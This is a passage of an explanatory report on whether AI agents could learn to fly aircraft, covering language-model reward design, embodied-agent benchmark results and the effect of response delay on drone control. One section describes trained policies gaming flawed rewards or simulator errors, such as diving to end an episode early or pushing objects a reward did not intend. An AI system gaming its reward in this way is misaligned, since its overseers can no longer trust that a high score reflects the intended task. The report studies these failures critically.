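An agent could practise system identification on the Stanford team's published flight logs, though these cover only a five-kilogram aerobatic model. Engineers have also published models of full-sized helicopters. In *Online Adaptive Helicopter Control Using Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming*, Helder, van Kampen and Pavel (2021) trained controllers on a simulation model of the Bo 105, a twin-engined helicopter. Two learned policies worked the collective and the fore-and-aft cyclic, while conventional controllers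 worked the other controls. In one test an engine failed during the descent, and the simulated helicopter still touched down within safe limits, moving at 3.1 metres per second forward and 0.8 downward.

All of this took place in a simulator with perfect sensors and no turbulence. Helder and colleagues call their model rather simple. It needed much less collective than the real aircraft did in flight tests, and it left out ground effect, the extra lift a rotor gets close to the ground. An agent that learned to land in this model would have learned to use the wrong amount of collective for the real aircraft.

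Certified training simulators should be better, because regulators approve them for particular types of aircraft after comparing them with recordings from real flights. Test pilots have therefore already done much of the flying that the Stanford team had to do itself. But the flight data usually belong to the manufacturer, and the simulators are physical machines that pilots sit in and fly in real time. Reinforcement learning works best with software that an agent can copy and run much faster than real time. A certified simulator also represents a type of aircraft rather than an individual aircraft, so it wouldn't include a change like the Stanford team's sensor package.

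An agent could try to learn on the real aircraft instead of from the expert. Helder and colleagues designed their method for this. It fits a small model of the helicopter during flight and adjusts the controller as it goes. In simulation, the policies began to follow their targets after about ten seconds of learning, and with the best settings all 100 training runs ended without loss of control. But ten seconds is a long time for an unstable machine. By Sissingh's figures for the R-4B, an uncorrected swing in a hover would grow to four times its size in that time.

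A more cautious approach would be to practise on a published model, hover briefly and gently with a safety pilot ready to take over, refit the model to that flight, and repeat. This is the Stanford loop with a different starting point. It might well work, but somebody has to supply the safety pilot and the aircraft, and the first controller has to fly well enough to produce useful data.

### Language models as reward designers

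Engineers had to write the reward for the Stanford helicopters, set up the optimisation, look at the result and decide what to change. This work is mostly programming, and language models have been able to do a good part of it since GPT-4.

Most later systems copy an early one called Eureka. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that Eureka gives a language model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and the model writes a reward function as a short program. According to Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, the model writes 16 candidate rewards, reinforcement learning trains a policy with each, and the model then uses statistics on how each reward term changed during training to write an improved set. For a hover, these statistics might show that the position error had shrunk but the control movements were just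 as jerky, which would suggest a larger penalty for jerkiness.

Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. When its developers removed the detailed statistics on the results of practice, Eureka's average score on the main group of tasks fell by 28.6%, so much of the benefit came from that feedback. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can refine a reward but still depends on people to define good performance.

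DrEureka extended the method to real robots. Its language model writes the reward and also sets the ranges for domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training. On a real four-legged robot, a policy trained with a plain Eureka reward didn't walk. DrEureka's best policy walked at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the human-designed version. Part of the improvement came from telling the language model to write a safe reward, since a policy can otherwise raise its simulated score by overworking the motors.

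An agent could use the manual at this point. The manual's limits on airspeed and rotor speed can become penalties in the reward, and its recommended glide speed can become a target. The agent can then practice in the simulator to find control movements that stay within the limits and meet the target.

Later systems have taken over more of the engineer's work. CurricuLLM (2025) has the language model divide a task into a series of easier ones and write a reward for each. On a simulated humanoid robot that had to move at a set speed, this gave an average error of 0.46 metres per second, compared with 0.41 for a human-designed reward and 1.13 for a single reward that the language model wrote in one go. In HARBOR (2026), a team of agents installs the simulator, builds the task, writes the reward and trains the policy. The resulting policies succeeded in 88.5% to 100% of attempts on four simulated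 robot-arm tasks, including stacking three cubes.

It is less clear that methods for designing rewards have improved much since Eureka. Li and colleagues report on BIRD, a 2026 comparison that re-ran six published methods with the same training budget. One method, REvolve, led on most groups of tasks, but most of the other differences between methods were within the margin of error.

The method needs a lot of computing, but its language-model fees are low. A standard search in BIRD trains 40 policies. One full run of Eurekaverse, which has a language model write training environments instead of rewards, takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors but costs only about $15 in model fees. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids these training runs by having the agent rewrite the control program after each trial, so each revision requires only one attempt, but its peak performance is lower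 on tasks that benefit from long training.

An agent may not need reinforcement learning if it can read the simulator's code. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a coding agent studies the program that computes the environment's behaviour, writes a policy directly, tests it and revises it. This method avoids the training but still depends on an accurate simulator, because a policy derived from wrong equations will also be wrong.

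### How a policy exploits the reward or the simulator

Training raises the score in any way the reward and the simulator allow, including ways nobody intended. The simple hover reward given earlier has a serious flaw of this kind. A beginner's hover that wobbles enough to lose 2 points a second will lose 70 points over a 35-second flight. If the simulation stops when the helicopter hits the ground, a policy that dives straight down might lose only 20 points, so training would favour the dive.

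The standard remedy is a large penalty for crashing, which Ng and colleagues set at 50,000 points. Unusually, their simulator declared a crash whenever the recorded flights contained too little relevant data to calculate what would happen next. In effect, this also stopped the policy from earning points in conditions the simulator could not predict reliably.

Real cases are often less obvious than a dive. Li and colleagues mention a generated reward for folding a chair that encouraged the robot to unfold it, and another that led to pushing an object instead of picking it up. In the BIRD comparison, 9 of 67 walking and crawling policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the reference score, but the two people who watched them judged all nine unnatural. The benchmark's scores matched human ratings of whether the robot had done the task less closely on that set of humanoid tasks,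 where the correlation was 0.26, than on a set of simpler robot-arm tasks, where it was 0.78.

Errors in the simulator cause similar trouble even when the reward is sensible. In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues at Stanford spent about an hour choosing reward weights for the flip, until the controller could flip indefinitely in simulation. On the real helicopter it oscillated. They knew this was wrong because their pilot's real flips didn't oscillate, so they raised the penalty for sudden control changes. This made the controller avoid a style of flying that worked only in the simulator, but left the simulator's errors in place.

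When agents also build the simulator, more errors are possible. In a project described by Li and colleagues, coding agents built 25 robot simulations, and another agent tried to break each one using only movements the robot was allowed to make. It found a real defect in about three-quarters of them. An agent could run such tests before training to find inconsistencies in a simulator or rewards for the wrong outcome, but the tests can't reveal that a simulated rotor gives 10% too much lift, because that simulator would still be consistent. Ng and colleagues had set aside 140 seconds of recorded real flight to catch an error like that, but an agent with only a manual and a generic simulator has no such recording.

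## What can general AI agents do today when they are given a robot?

In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight general AI agents on an unusually wide range of simulated robots. The exam has 1,156 tasks on 47 robots, including single arms, humanoids, four-legged robots, drones and a car. In one task a robot hand has to open a jam jar, and in another a humanoid has to head a ball ten times in a row.

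The agent receives a goal, usually in writing, and access to the robot's control interface. It can choose each movement itself, write a control program or train a policy, and it would have the same three options with a helicopter. A program that the agent can't alter checks whether the robot met the goal, so the agent can't pass by falsely claiming success.

Wang and colleagues report results on a core set of 456 hard tasks, which excludes tasks they judged easy and tasks that GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had already solved. The scores are therefore lower than they would be on the whole exam. They may also be slightly unfair to GPT-6 Astra, which is in the same family as Luna and probably finds similar tasks easy.

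### Unlimited practice and first attempts

The same task can come in up to three settings, which differ in what the agent knows and whether it can start again.

- In the Privileged setting, the agent has the simulator to itself. It can read the exact position of every object, try a movement, put everything back and try again as often as time allows. It then hands in an answer, usually a recording of the robot's movements, and a separate program replays it.
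- In the Standard setting, the agent gets only what the robot's sensors provide, such as camera images and joint angles. Most tasks allow no reset, so a dropped object stays dropped. The simulation pauses while the model thinks.
- The Realtime setting is the same as Standard except that the simulation keeps running while the model thinks. Wang and colleagues used it only for tasks that involve fast movement.

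The Privileged setting is like practising in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, while the Standard setting is like a first attempt on a real machine, except that a real machine wouldn't pause while the model computes its next action.

| Model | Privileged (391 tasks) | Standard (456 tasks) | Realtime (54 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.5% | 33.6% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.3% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
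| Gemini 4 Argon | 42.7% | 24.1% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 10.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.8% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 9.5% | 3.7% | 1.9% |

The columns cover different sets of tasks, so the fairest comparison uses the 391 tasks that have both a Privileged and a Standard version. GPT-6 Astra solved 303 of these (77%) in the Privileged setting and 116 (30%) in the Standard setting. It failed 191 of those 303 tasks in the Standard setting, where it lacked the extra access.

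In one household task, for example, a two-armed robot on wheels has to carry three sheets of plywood in from the garden. In the Privileged setting, Claude Opus 5.5 kept a copy of the simulator running and wrote separate programs for grasping, opening the door and carrying. It tested each program in the copy, where it could reset after a fall, and its answer passed after 72 minutes. In the Standard setting, Claude had the robot pick up two sheets, then drove it backwards and sideways in a single command without checking the cameras on the way. The robot hit a curb and tipped over.

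A Privileged success is limited evidence of skill. In most tasks the agent only has to find one sequence of movements that works from one exact starting position, and the checking program replays that sequence without any correction. This is enough to stack blocks in a simulator that behaves the same way every time, but it would fail for a hovering helicopter, which needs constant correction. The 77% therefore corresponds to the first of the four claims about learning to fly, that something worked once in simulation.

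The Standard score has its own weakness, since each agent attempted each test only once. It also depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the Standard tests in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 22% in Claude Code, Anthropic's. The Claude Code runs used an adapter to translate between the two companies' formats, so 22% may understate what the model can do there. Still, the 12-point difference is larger than the gap between the first and third models in the table.

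### What the agents gain from practice

The Privileged setting mainly adds exact knowledge of where everything is and unlimited retries. To find out which matters more, Wang and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra with the ordinary sensors plus one or both of these. The retries included the ability to save the simulation at any moment and return to it later.

| What GPT-6 Astra had | All 391 tasks | The 50 of these run in real time |
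|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% | 30% |
| Sensors and exact object positions | 45% | 38% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% | 64% |
| Sensors and both | 68% | 80% |
| The Privileged setting | 77% | 84% |

(The first figure is 28% instead of 30% because 50 of the tasks ran in real time here.)

Being able to try again helped more than knowing exactly where things were, and the difference was much larger on real-time tasks. These tasks are the most like flying because the robot has to catch, strike or keep its footing while things move. On them, knowing the ball's exact position raised success by 8 points, while being able to retry raised it by 34.

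The agent's use of retries is less encouraging. Of its 206 successes with unlimited resets, only 14% came in the first episode. Another 66% came in an episode that started from a saved point partway through the task, so the agent could repeat the hard part without redoing the easy part. A student pilot can also practice this way in a simulator, by starting every autorotation at 500 feet, but then has to fly the whole approach in one go. In the exam, the task counts as solved once the last part works, even if the agent never completes the whole task in a single run.

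### Precise movements and balance

Wang and colleagues had another AI agent divide most of the core tasks into stages, such as opening a fridge or putting a tomato in it, and label the stage where each failed attempt went wrong. They call a stage precise if it requires a tight fit, an exact position or path, or contact with a moving object, and coarse if it only requires something like getting an object into a container or opening a door.

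Attempts that reached a precise stage failed there 22% of the time in the Privileged setting and 56% in the Standard setting. For coarse stages, the failure rate rose only from 22% to 38%. Fitting parts together was one of the worst cases, with failures rising from 34% to 80%. In one attempt at assembling a fan, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed on the front guard while holding it 36 to 39 degrees out of line, when the fit allowed only 5 degrees.

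The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more help on the Standard tests it had failed and counted how many it solved. It would solve some of them on a second try even without more help, so they used a near-repeat of the original run as a baseline.

| Help given | Failures at precise stages now solved (of 91) | Failures at coarse stages now solved (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| None (a near-repeat) | 19% | 14% |
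| Exact object positions | 21% | 34% |
| Unlimited resets | 36% | 44% |
| Both | 47% | 67% |

Providing exact positions helped with coarse stages but was almost useless by itself for precise ones, where it fixed about two more failures than trying again. This fits the distinction between procedural and motor knowledge. An agent that knows exactly where the keyhole is still has to move to find out how far its movements miss. However, the evidence is limited to one model, the precise and coarse failures come largely from different groups of tasks, and the labels don't distinguish perception errors from control errors.

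In the baseline row, GPT-6 Astra solved 14% to 19% of its earlier failures just by taking the test again. Its overall score hardly changed, so it must also have failed some tests it had passed before. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same mixture of passes and failures on cockpit procedures.

Agents also have trouble keeping a robot upright. Across both settings, they failed 45% of the time in stages that required walking, jumping or balancing, compared with 20% in stages such as opening doors and pressing buttons. Even robots on wheels fell over. In a task that involved putting three batteries in a wastebasket, the three strongest agents each disposed of the first battery and then tipped the robot over on the way to the second. GPT-6 Astra caught the base on a door frame, spent about three minutes getting the robot upright again and was still holding the second battery when time ran out.

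Different models often failed at the same point. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same Standard test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time, compared with the 31% expected by chance. A second model would therefore be a weaker backup than its own score suggests. It would still help somewhat, because the three agents together solved 48% of the Standard tests, while the best one alone solved 34%.

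### When the agents trained a policy

The exam's soccer task comes closest to the Stanford helicopter team's learning process. The agent has two humanoid robots and must control every joint, so it needs a way to walk before it can play. Its opponent already has a trained policy.

The task comes in two versions. In one, the agent gets a graphics processor, a reinforcement learning library and copies of the match to train in. In the other, it gets only ordinary processors and must either write the walking program by hand or build its own learning code.

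| Standard and Realtime attempts | With training equipment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 20 |
| Trained a policy by reinforcement learning | 17 | 0 |
| Scored at least one goal | 9 | 3 |
| Won | 4 | 0 |

All four winners used a policy they had trained. GPT-6 Astra won one match 10–8 with policies it had trained for walking and ball control, plus tactics it had written. Without the equipment for training, it wrote a walking program and tuned the program's parameters by automated search. Its robots fell 59 times, and it lost 3–13.

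Within four hours, a general agent can set up reinforcement learning and produce a controller for an unstable machine that beats an existing controller, but the equipped version did so in only 4 of 20 attempts. The comparison can't show that training caused the wins, because the two versions also differ in computing power, and the equipped version's instructions include an example of how to train a walking policy. Wang and colleagues also point out that this is only one task.

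All five further wins in the Privileged setting reused the opponent's own walking network, which came with the simulator. That is a sensible way to win, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have learned to walk.

Elsewhere in the exam, the agents almost never trained a policy. Wang and colleagues had an agent classify 1,489 attempts by method, and only six involved training, partly because few tasks came with the equipment for it. In the Standard setting, 61% of attempts used direct control, in which the model chose one short burst of movement at a time. In the Realtime setting, 97% used a program because the model had no time to choose each movement.

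A good program can be enough for an agent to control a robot in real time. GPT-6 Astra played a badminton match by writing a program that located the shuttlecock with two cameras, fitted an air-resistance model to its flight and swung the racket. Fitting that model is a simple form of system identification. Whenever play paused, the agent read the program's logs and revised it, and it won 11–4.

### Flying robots and changed physics

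The exam contains little flying. One group of nine tasks, adapted from the AM-Bench benchmark, uses an aerial robot that handles objects. Only two of these tasks are in the core set, too few to give a meaningful success rate. The failure analysis includes only three failed attempts by this robot, which lost its hold on an object each time.

RoboEngineer, a group of 30 tasks written for the exam, is much closer to learning to fly in a simulator. Its robots include drones, a racing car, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The agent tunes a controller in a simulator it can use freely, then runs the controller in a second simulator whose physics differ in ways the agent isn't told about. The agent can study what went wrong and refine the controller, which the exam then scores on runs the agent hasn't seen.

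This is the Stanford loop of flying, correcting and flying again, but with a second simulator in place of the real aircraft. The drone tasks include wind forces fitted to real flight logs and the extra lift near the ground, which Helder and colleagues' helicopter model left out.

A student pilot practises extensively in an imperfect simulator before first flying the real helicopter. Neither of the main settings tests this process. In the Privileged setting, the agent practises on the same simulator used to grade it, and in the Standard setting, it usually has nothing to practise on.

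The results on these tasks are only moderately good. The three strongest agents together succeeded in at least 60% of their attempts in only one of the 22 groups with five or more Standard tests, a group on handling objects safely. RoboEngineer, which has 15 tasks in the core set, is one of the other 21 groups, so their success rate on it was below 60%. Its second simulator also differs from the first only in ways that a programmer thought of and put in.

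### Agents on real robots

Wang and colleagues also tested two of the agents on a real robot arm, in a demonstration separate from the exam. The arm had to move a metal loop along a bent wire without letting the loop touch the wire. Each agent sent simple commands such as up, left or rotate, and had eight trials in a row.

GPT-6 Astra covered an average of 65% of the wire in its first four trials and 94% in its last four, and it reached the end without touching the wire in the seventh and eighth trials. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 35% to 62.5% and never finished. The agents may have been learning from their mistakes, but each ran only one series of trials, so luck could also explain part of the rise. The wire also stays still between commands, unlike a helicopter.

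*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a better result from an independent test on real arms. GPT-6 Astra chose each gripper position itself and placed a block correctly in 19 of 20 trials. Trials averaged 2.5 minutes, with the arm limited to a quarter of its normal speed. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would do at least this well in about 7% of 20-trial tests.

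A system called ENPIRE has the highest reported success rate. Its developers gave coding agents a way to repeatedly reset a real scene, run a policy, check the outcome and improve the policy. Wang and colleagues report that policies trained this way succeeded 99% of the time on dexterous tasks such as organising a box of pins. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, add that ENPIRE resets the scene automatically, runs on a fleet of two-armed robots, and makes discoveries faster with a larger fleet.

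ENPIRE gives a real robot something close to the unlimited resets that helped GPT-6 Astra so much in simulation, but people had to supply the robots, the automatic resetting and the means of checking. This works for a box of pins because a failed attempt takes only a few seconds and doesn't destroy the robot. A helicopter that has hit the ground can't be reset this way. Even with a 99% success rate, a robot has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred attempts, if every attempt has the same chance of success.

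Huang and colleagues' own system, RAX, also learns on the robot itself but trains no policy. The agent gets an instruction, at most a few goal images or demonstrations, and a fixed number of episodes to explore. It tries the task, works out why it failed and turns what worked into a program that runs without the model. If the program meets a situation it can't handle, it stops and returns control to the agent, which revises the code. Programs that have succeeded unaided go into a library for later tasks.

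People gave RAX connections to each robot's cameras, depth sensors and force sensors, and the low-level controllers that move the joints. They gave it no demonstrations of the tasks, except on one simulated humanoid benchmark, where it received three human-guided demonstrations per task and the competing methods used 100.

On five simulated benchmarks, RAX beat the best earlier results by an average of 37 percentage points, though by only 8 on the humanoid benchmark. On real robots, Huang and colleagues say that it "masters" five tabletop tasks, including inserting a peg, wiping off a stain and putting a banana in an air fryer, as well as a long tidying job with a wheeled robot. Few earlier systems could attempt this range of tasks without human demonstrations. However, "masters" is less informative than a success rate, and the tasks covered only two robots.

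RAX also made useful changes that nobody had programmed. When its depth camera was inaccurate, it touched objects with the gripper to locate them. After it hit a cabinet, it began checking for clearance before every turn of the base. Its method would need changing for a helicopter, because it wrote that safety check only after the collision.

Huang and colleagues report that the SimEX agent first develops its skills in a simulated copy of the real workspace, then makes only a few trials on the real robot. This approach would suit an aircraft best. The reported work uses only one type of robot, which handles objects on a table with a simple two-fingered gripper.

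The agents' speed as engineers may be the most impressive part of this record. Wang and colleagues describe Project Fetch, an Anthropic experiment in which teams of people programmed a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, later did all the tasks that the teams had completed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team. *EmboCoach-Bench* (Lei, 2026) also tests agents as engineers. They develop robots by repeatedly running their work in a simulator and debugging it, instead of performing the movements themselves.

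### How much the ready-made functions matter

Ready-made functions can supply much of a robot's skill, as the built-in autopilot does for many drones. For example, a "pick up" function can find a cup, plan a path to it, close the gripper and lift, so the agent only has to choose the function and specify the cup. If the interface accepts only joint angles, the agent also has to find the cup and work out how to move the arm and gripper.

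*CaP-X*, by Fu, Yu and colleagues, presents a framework for studying agents that control robot arms by writing programs. The functions the agents can use range from convenient ones that do a lot to basic ones that do little. Wang and colleagues say this work shows that success depends on the functions designers provide. Ge and colleagues describe the choice of functions as a trade-off, since a convenient function is easier to use but allows fewer kinds of movement.

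A score from an interface with convenient functions is therefore a poor guide to how the same agent would do with basic ones.

Agents can now write some of these functions themselves. In URAI, Ge and colleagues' system, one agent writes tools for complete motions, such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere. A second agent looks at the scene, calls a tool, looks at the result and decides what to do next. People guided the first agent in plain language, and the researchers froze the tools before the test.

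Four models each served as the second agent on five simulated tasks, with five episodes per task. They succeeded in 53 of 100 episodes with the tools, and in 18 when they chose the gripper's positions directly.

More than half of that gain comes from one task, swapping two blocks. The models went from 0 successes out of 20 to 19, using tools that included a procedure suited to that task. On the other four tasks combined, successes rose from 18 to 34 out of 80. That is still a large improvement, but it started from a low rate, and one of the four tasks, pouring balls into a vase, also had a special tool. The programming agent had written it after a first round of that task.

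The second agent's decisions also mattered. Ge and colleagues had two of the models use the same tools to write a complete program in advance, then ran it unsupervised. This succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes, compared with 28 of 50 when the models looked again after each tool call. Even when all its parts are good, a fixed plan is fragile because it can't react if a block slips.

A person using the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes, while the best model succeeded in 15. So the tools were adequate for most of these tasks, and much of the models' failure came from how they used them.

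Ge and colleagues also ran URAI on a real two-armed robot, on seven tasks that included folding cloth and playing tic-tac-toe. It succeeded in all three tic-tac-toe trials and finished 2.7 times faster than an earlier system that had the same model choose every motion. The earlier system used a different robot, so the tools may not account for all the difference in speed.

### Borrowing skill from a trained robot model

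An agent can call a model that has already learned how to move a robot, instead of working out the movements itself. A vision-language-action model is a neural network trained on robot data, usually recordings of people operating robots by remote control. It takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. It learns to move from examples, as the Stanford controllers did from their pilot, but one model can perform many tasks and work with several robots.

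Huang and colleagues explain that a model of this type typically needs a new set of recordings for each new robot or task, and has trouble with anything the recordings don't cover. On RoboDojo, the benchmark that supplied the five URAI tasks, Ge and colleagues report that trained models of this and a related type typically keep only 12% to 16% of their success rate when the objects are rearranged at random. A model that succeeded half the time would then succeed about 7% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, using a set of tools made for the benchmark, kept 87% of its success rate.

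In familiar conditions, though, the trained models can be better at continuous movement. The three leading models on the public ranking poured liquid into a cup 57% to 64% of the time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 8% of the time with the benchmark's own tools and in two of five attempts with URAI. It did better than those three at stacking blocks, succeeding 88% of the time against at most 72%. The test conditions differed somewhat and five episodes is very few, but the pattern makes sense because stacking depends on working out where things go and pouring depends on judging the tilt well.

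The agent and the trained model can work together. The agent plans the job and sends the model one instruction at a time, such as "pick up the mug." The model controls the arm until the movement ends or the agent stops it. The agent then looks to see whether the mug is in the gripper, and either continues or tries something else.

Wang and colleagues describe several systems that give the agent trained models as tools, including RoboClaw and Harness VLA. A third, the Physical Agency orchestrator, can combine calls to trained models with ordinary programmed skills, and it checks the result and recovers from failures. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 similarly pairs a reasoning model with a vision-language-action model. Ge and colleagues mention another arrangement, in which the trained model proposes each movement and the agent accepts or corrects it.

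The EmbodiedSWE project uses the solutions that coding agents find to train vision-language-action models. A movement that an agent found through slow search can then become a fast skill that works without the agent.

For a helicopter, this arrangement would put a trained flying model between the agent and the controls. To train that model, somebody would have to record skilled pilots flying that type of aircraft, preferably in both calm and rough wind conditions. The agent would plan the flight and help recover when something went wrong. It would also be limited by the model's weaknesses, and could correct only those it noticed in time.

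### Rapid progress and persistent unreliability

People who emphasise progress can point to how little preparation these agents need. Huang and colleagues see the old method of teaching robots from human demonstrations as the bottleneck, because every new machine needs its own demonstrations and can't go far beyond them. An agent that explores and writes its own programs can start on a new robot once someone connects the interface. Lei expects a shift from "labor-intensive manual tuning" towards engineering that agents do on their own.

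Results in simulation strongly support this view. The agents in the Embodied First Exam were general coding agents with no special training for its robots, and the best one solved most of a deliberately hard set of tasks when it could practise freely. An agent that can practise this way is useful even if it first succeeds on its fiftieth try, because it can keep the program that worked.

A more cautious reader would give more weight to the score without practice. Wang and colleagues call their test a first exam because they hope agents will take it before they enter the physical world, and they conclude that even the strongest agent has "much room for improvement". In half of the Standard tests, all three of the best agents failed. They also mention the roboticist Ken Goldberg, who argues that robots still need classical engineering because there is far less robot data than text and images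 on the internet. In his view, the system needs the planners and ready-made functions that people supply.

Both sides accept most of the same results, but they disagree about whether a robot's early failures are a normal part of learning or evidence that the robot can't do the job. For a robot sorting pins, early failures are part of learning and do little harm. A helicopter pilot can treat them that way only in the simulator. The useful measure is therefore how often a controller succeeds on its first real flight after unlimited simulator practice. Of the projects here, only RoboEngineer and SimEX are set up to approximate this measure.

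## Can a language model react fast enough to fly?

When a language model chooses every control movement itself, the aircraft keeps flying on the last command while the model computes the next one. In a drone test published in 2026, four leading models took 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per step. The Stanford team's controller for the R-50 helicopter chose a new movement every 0.02 seconds.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast an uncorrected error grows. If the error doubles every D seconds, then

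growth during a delay = 2^(delay ÷ D)

Sissingh calculated that the doubling time, D, is 5 seconds for the R-4B in a hover. Errors can grow faster in smaller or more agile aircraft, so the last column below uses a doubling time of 2 seconds.

| Delay | R-4B, doubling every 5 s | Faster aircraft, doubling every 2 s (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |
| 1.4 s | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
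| 0.02 s | 0.3% larger | 0.7% larger |

The wait for a correction can be twice as long as the model's response time. If a gust hits just after the harness sends an observation, the model's next answer won't be based on it, but the one after that can be. At 3.5 seconds per step, the wait can reach 7 seconds. By then the error has grown 2.6 times on the R-4B and 11 times on the faster aircraft.

A late correction can also be worse than none. The R-4B swings back and forth once every 16 seconds. Suppose a controller pushes against the helicopter's tilt from four seconds ago, a quarter of a swing earlier. If the helicopter was leaning furthest right then, the controller pushes left. But the helicopter is now passing through level and already moving left, so the push makes it swing further. A student's overcontrolling builds up this way.

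Pilots cope with delay by predicting where the aircraft is about to be, and a model could do the same. Prediction helps with a steady swing but not with a gust that hasn't arrived yet.

In an informal trial in April 2026, a hobbyist had Claude try to fly a Cessna in X-Plane 12, a flight simulator for home computers. Claude wrote a Python script to work the controls, revised it as it went, and crashed repeatedly. A post about the experiment attributes the crashes to the delay between observing an error and correcting it. That is plausible, because a script can react quickly but the aeroplane flies on while the model rewrites the script. But badly chosen numbers in the script would also cause crashes, and a single trial can't separate the two causes. A Cessna is also easier to fly than a hovering helicopter, since a light aeroplane tends to settle back into steady flight if left alone.

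### Chasing a slow target with a slow model

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, measured the effect of delay more carefully. Their benchmark, DroneCATS, gives a model the view from a drone's forward camera and an instruction such as "go to the white car". The model replies with one of four actions:

- "Go" moves the drone towards a point that the model picks in the image.
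- "Rotate" turns the drone on the spot to look around.
- "Think" holds position, and the model fills in a short written plan at the next step.
- "Finished" declares that the drone has arrived.

A conventional flight controller keeps the drone level and carries out the model's chosen action, so a slow answer can delay the drone but can't make it fall. A run succeeds only if the model declares arrival while the target is visible and within 5 metres outdoors or 2.5 metres indoors.

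The researchers tested ten models in 160 simulated runs each. The target moved in half of the runs and stayed still in the rest. The table shows the four frontier models, the largest open model, and a small model the researchers trained for the job.

| Model | Seconds per step | Still targets | Moving targets | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 | 77.5% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 52.5% | 40.0% | 46.2% |
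| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 2.0 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 46.3% | 63.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 52.5% | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, after training | 0.6 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 31.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall score even though it was the slowest of the six models. But Gemini and Claude Opus 5 did worse when the target moved, while the two faster frontier models did better. Park and colleagues attribute this difference to latency.

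The outdoor targets moved at only 0.3 metres per second, much slower than walking pace, but they were hard to catch because the drone spent so much time waiting for the model's next answer. One "go" command moves the drone at most 3 metres in 2.5 seconds. If the next answer takes another 3.5 seconds, the drone averages at most 0.5 metres per second, so it gains at most 0.2 metres per second on a target moving directly away. If the answer takes 1.4 seconds, the drone can gain more than twice as fast.

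Speed alone isn't enough. Qwen3.5-27B answered faster than any of the frontier models and still lost most of the moving targets. Some small models had a different problem. Qwen3.5-9B got within range of the target in 63% of its runs but succeeded in only 21%, mostly because it didn't declare arrival.

Park and colleagues measured the response times in the table with each model's extended reasoning, the private working-out before an answer, set to the lowest level available. In a related test with several drones, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 took 14 to 21 seconds per answer at a medium reasoning level. An uncorrected swing on the R-4B would grow about sevenfold in 14 seconds. The careful reasoning that makes these models good at hard problems is therefore mostly too slow for moment-to-moment flying.

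### The same test on a real drone

Park and colleagues then flew five of the models on a DJI Tello, a small indoor drone. Each model made ten flights to still targets and ten to moving ones, such as a toy plane pulled across the floor at 0.15 metres per second.

| Model | Still targets reached | Moving targets reached | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, after training | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 55% |
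| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, before training | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best model at finding stationary objects but never caught a moving one. The video and command links added delay to every step, which hurt the slow models most. The real drone also had to get within 1.5 metres of its target, closer than in the simulator, so the links may not account for the whole drop in performance from the simulator.

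Only the small trained model did better on the real drone than in simulation. Its training data contained no images from the benchmark's simulator or from the Tello. It beat Gemini by only two flights in 20 overall, but by a wider margin on moving targets. Speed probably explains part of this lead, but the model had also been trained to declare arrival. GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 2, the two fastest frontier models, would have been a better test of speed, but neither flew the drone in this comparison.

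A model of this size fits in the memory of a computer that a drone could carry, which would remove the delay of sending video elsewhere. But 0.6 seconds is still 30 times longer than the R-50 controller took. That is fast enough to steer a drone only if another program keeps it level.

### When the simulator waits for the model

A model may fail to stabilise an aircraft because it lacks the skill or because it responds too slowly. A simulator that pauses while the model computes can help distinguish these causes.

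Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a test, called RobotWorld, with 84 simulated robot tasks. Four involve flying. In one, a drone has to steady a payload and keep it steady. In another, it keeps a ball in the air by hitting it repeatedly. The other two are playing a volleyball match and balancing an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless the drone keeps moving to stay beneath it.

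Each model had one attempt at each of the four tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at three, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at one each, and Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at none. No model succeeded at the pendulum task. A single success shows that a model can do a task, but not how reliably it can do it.

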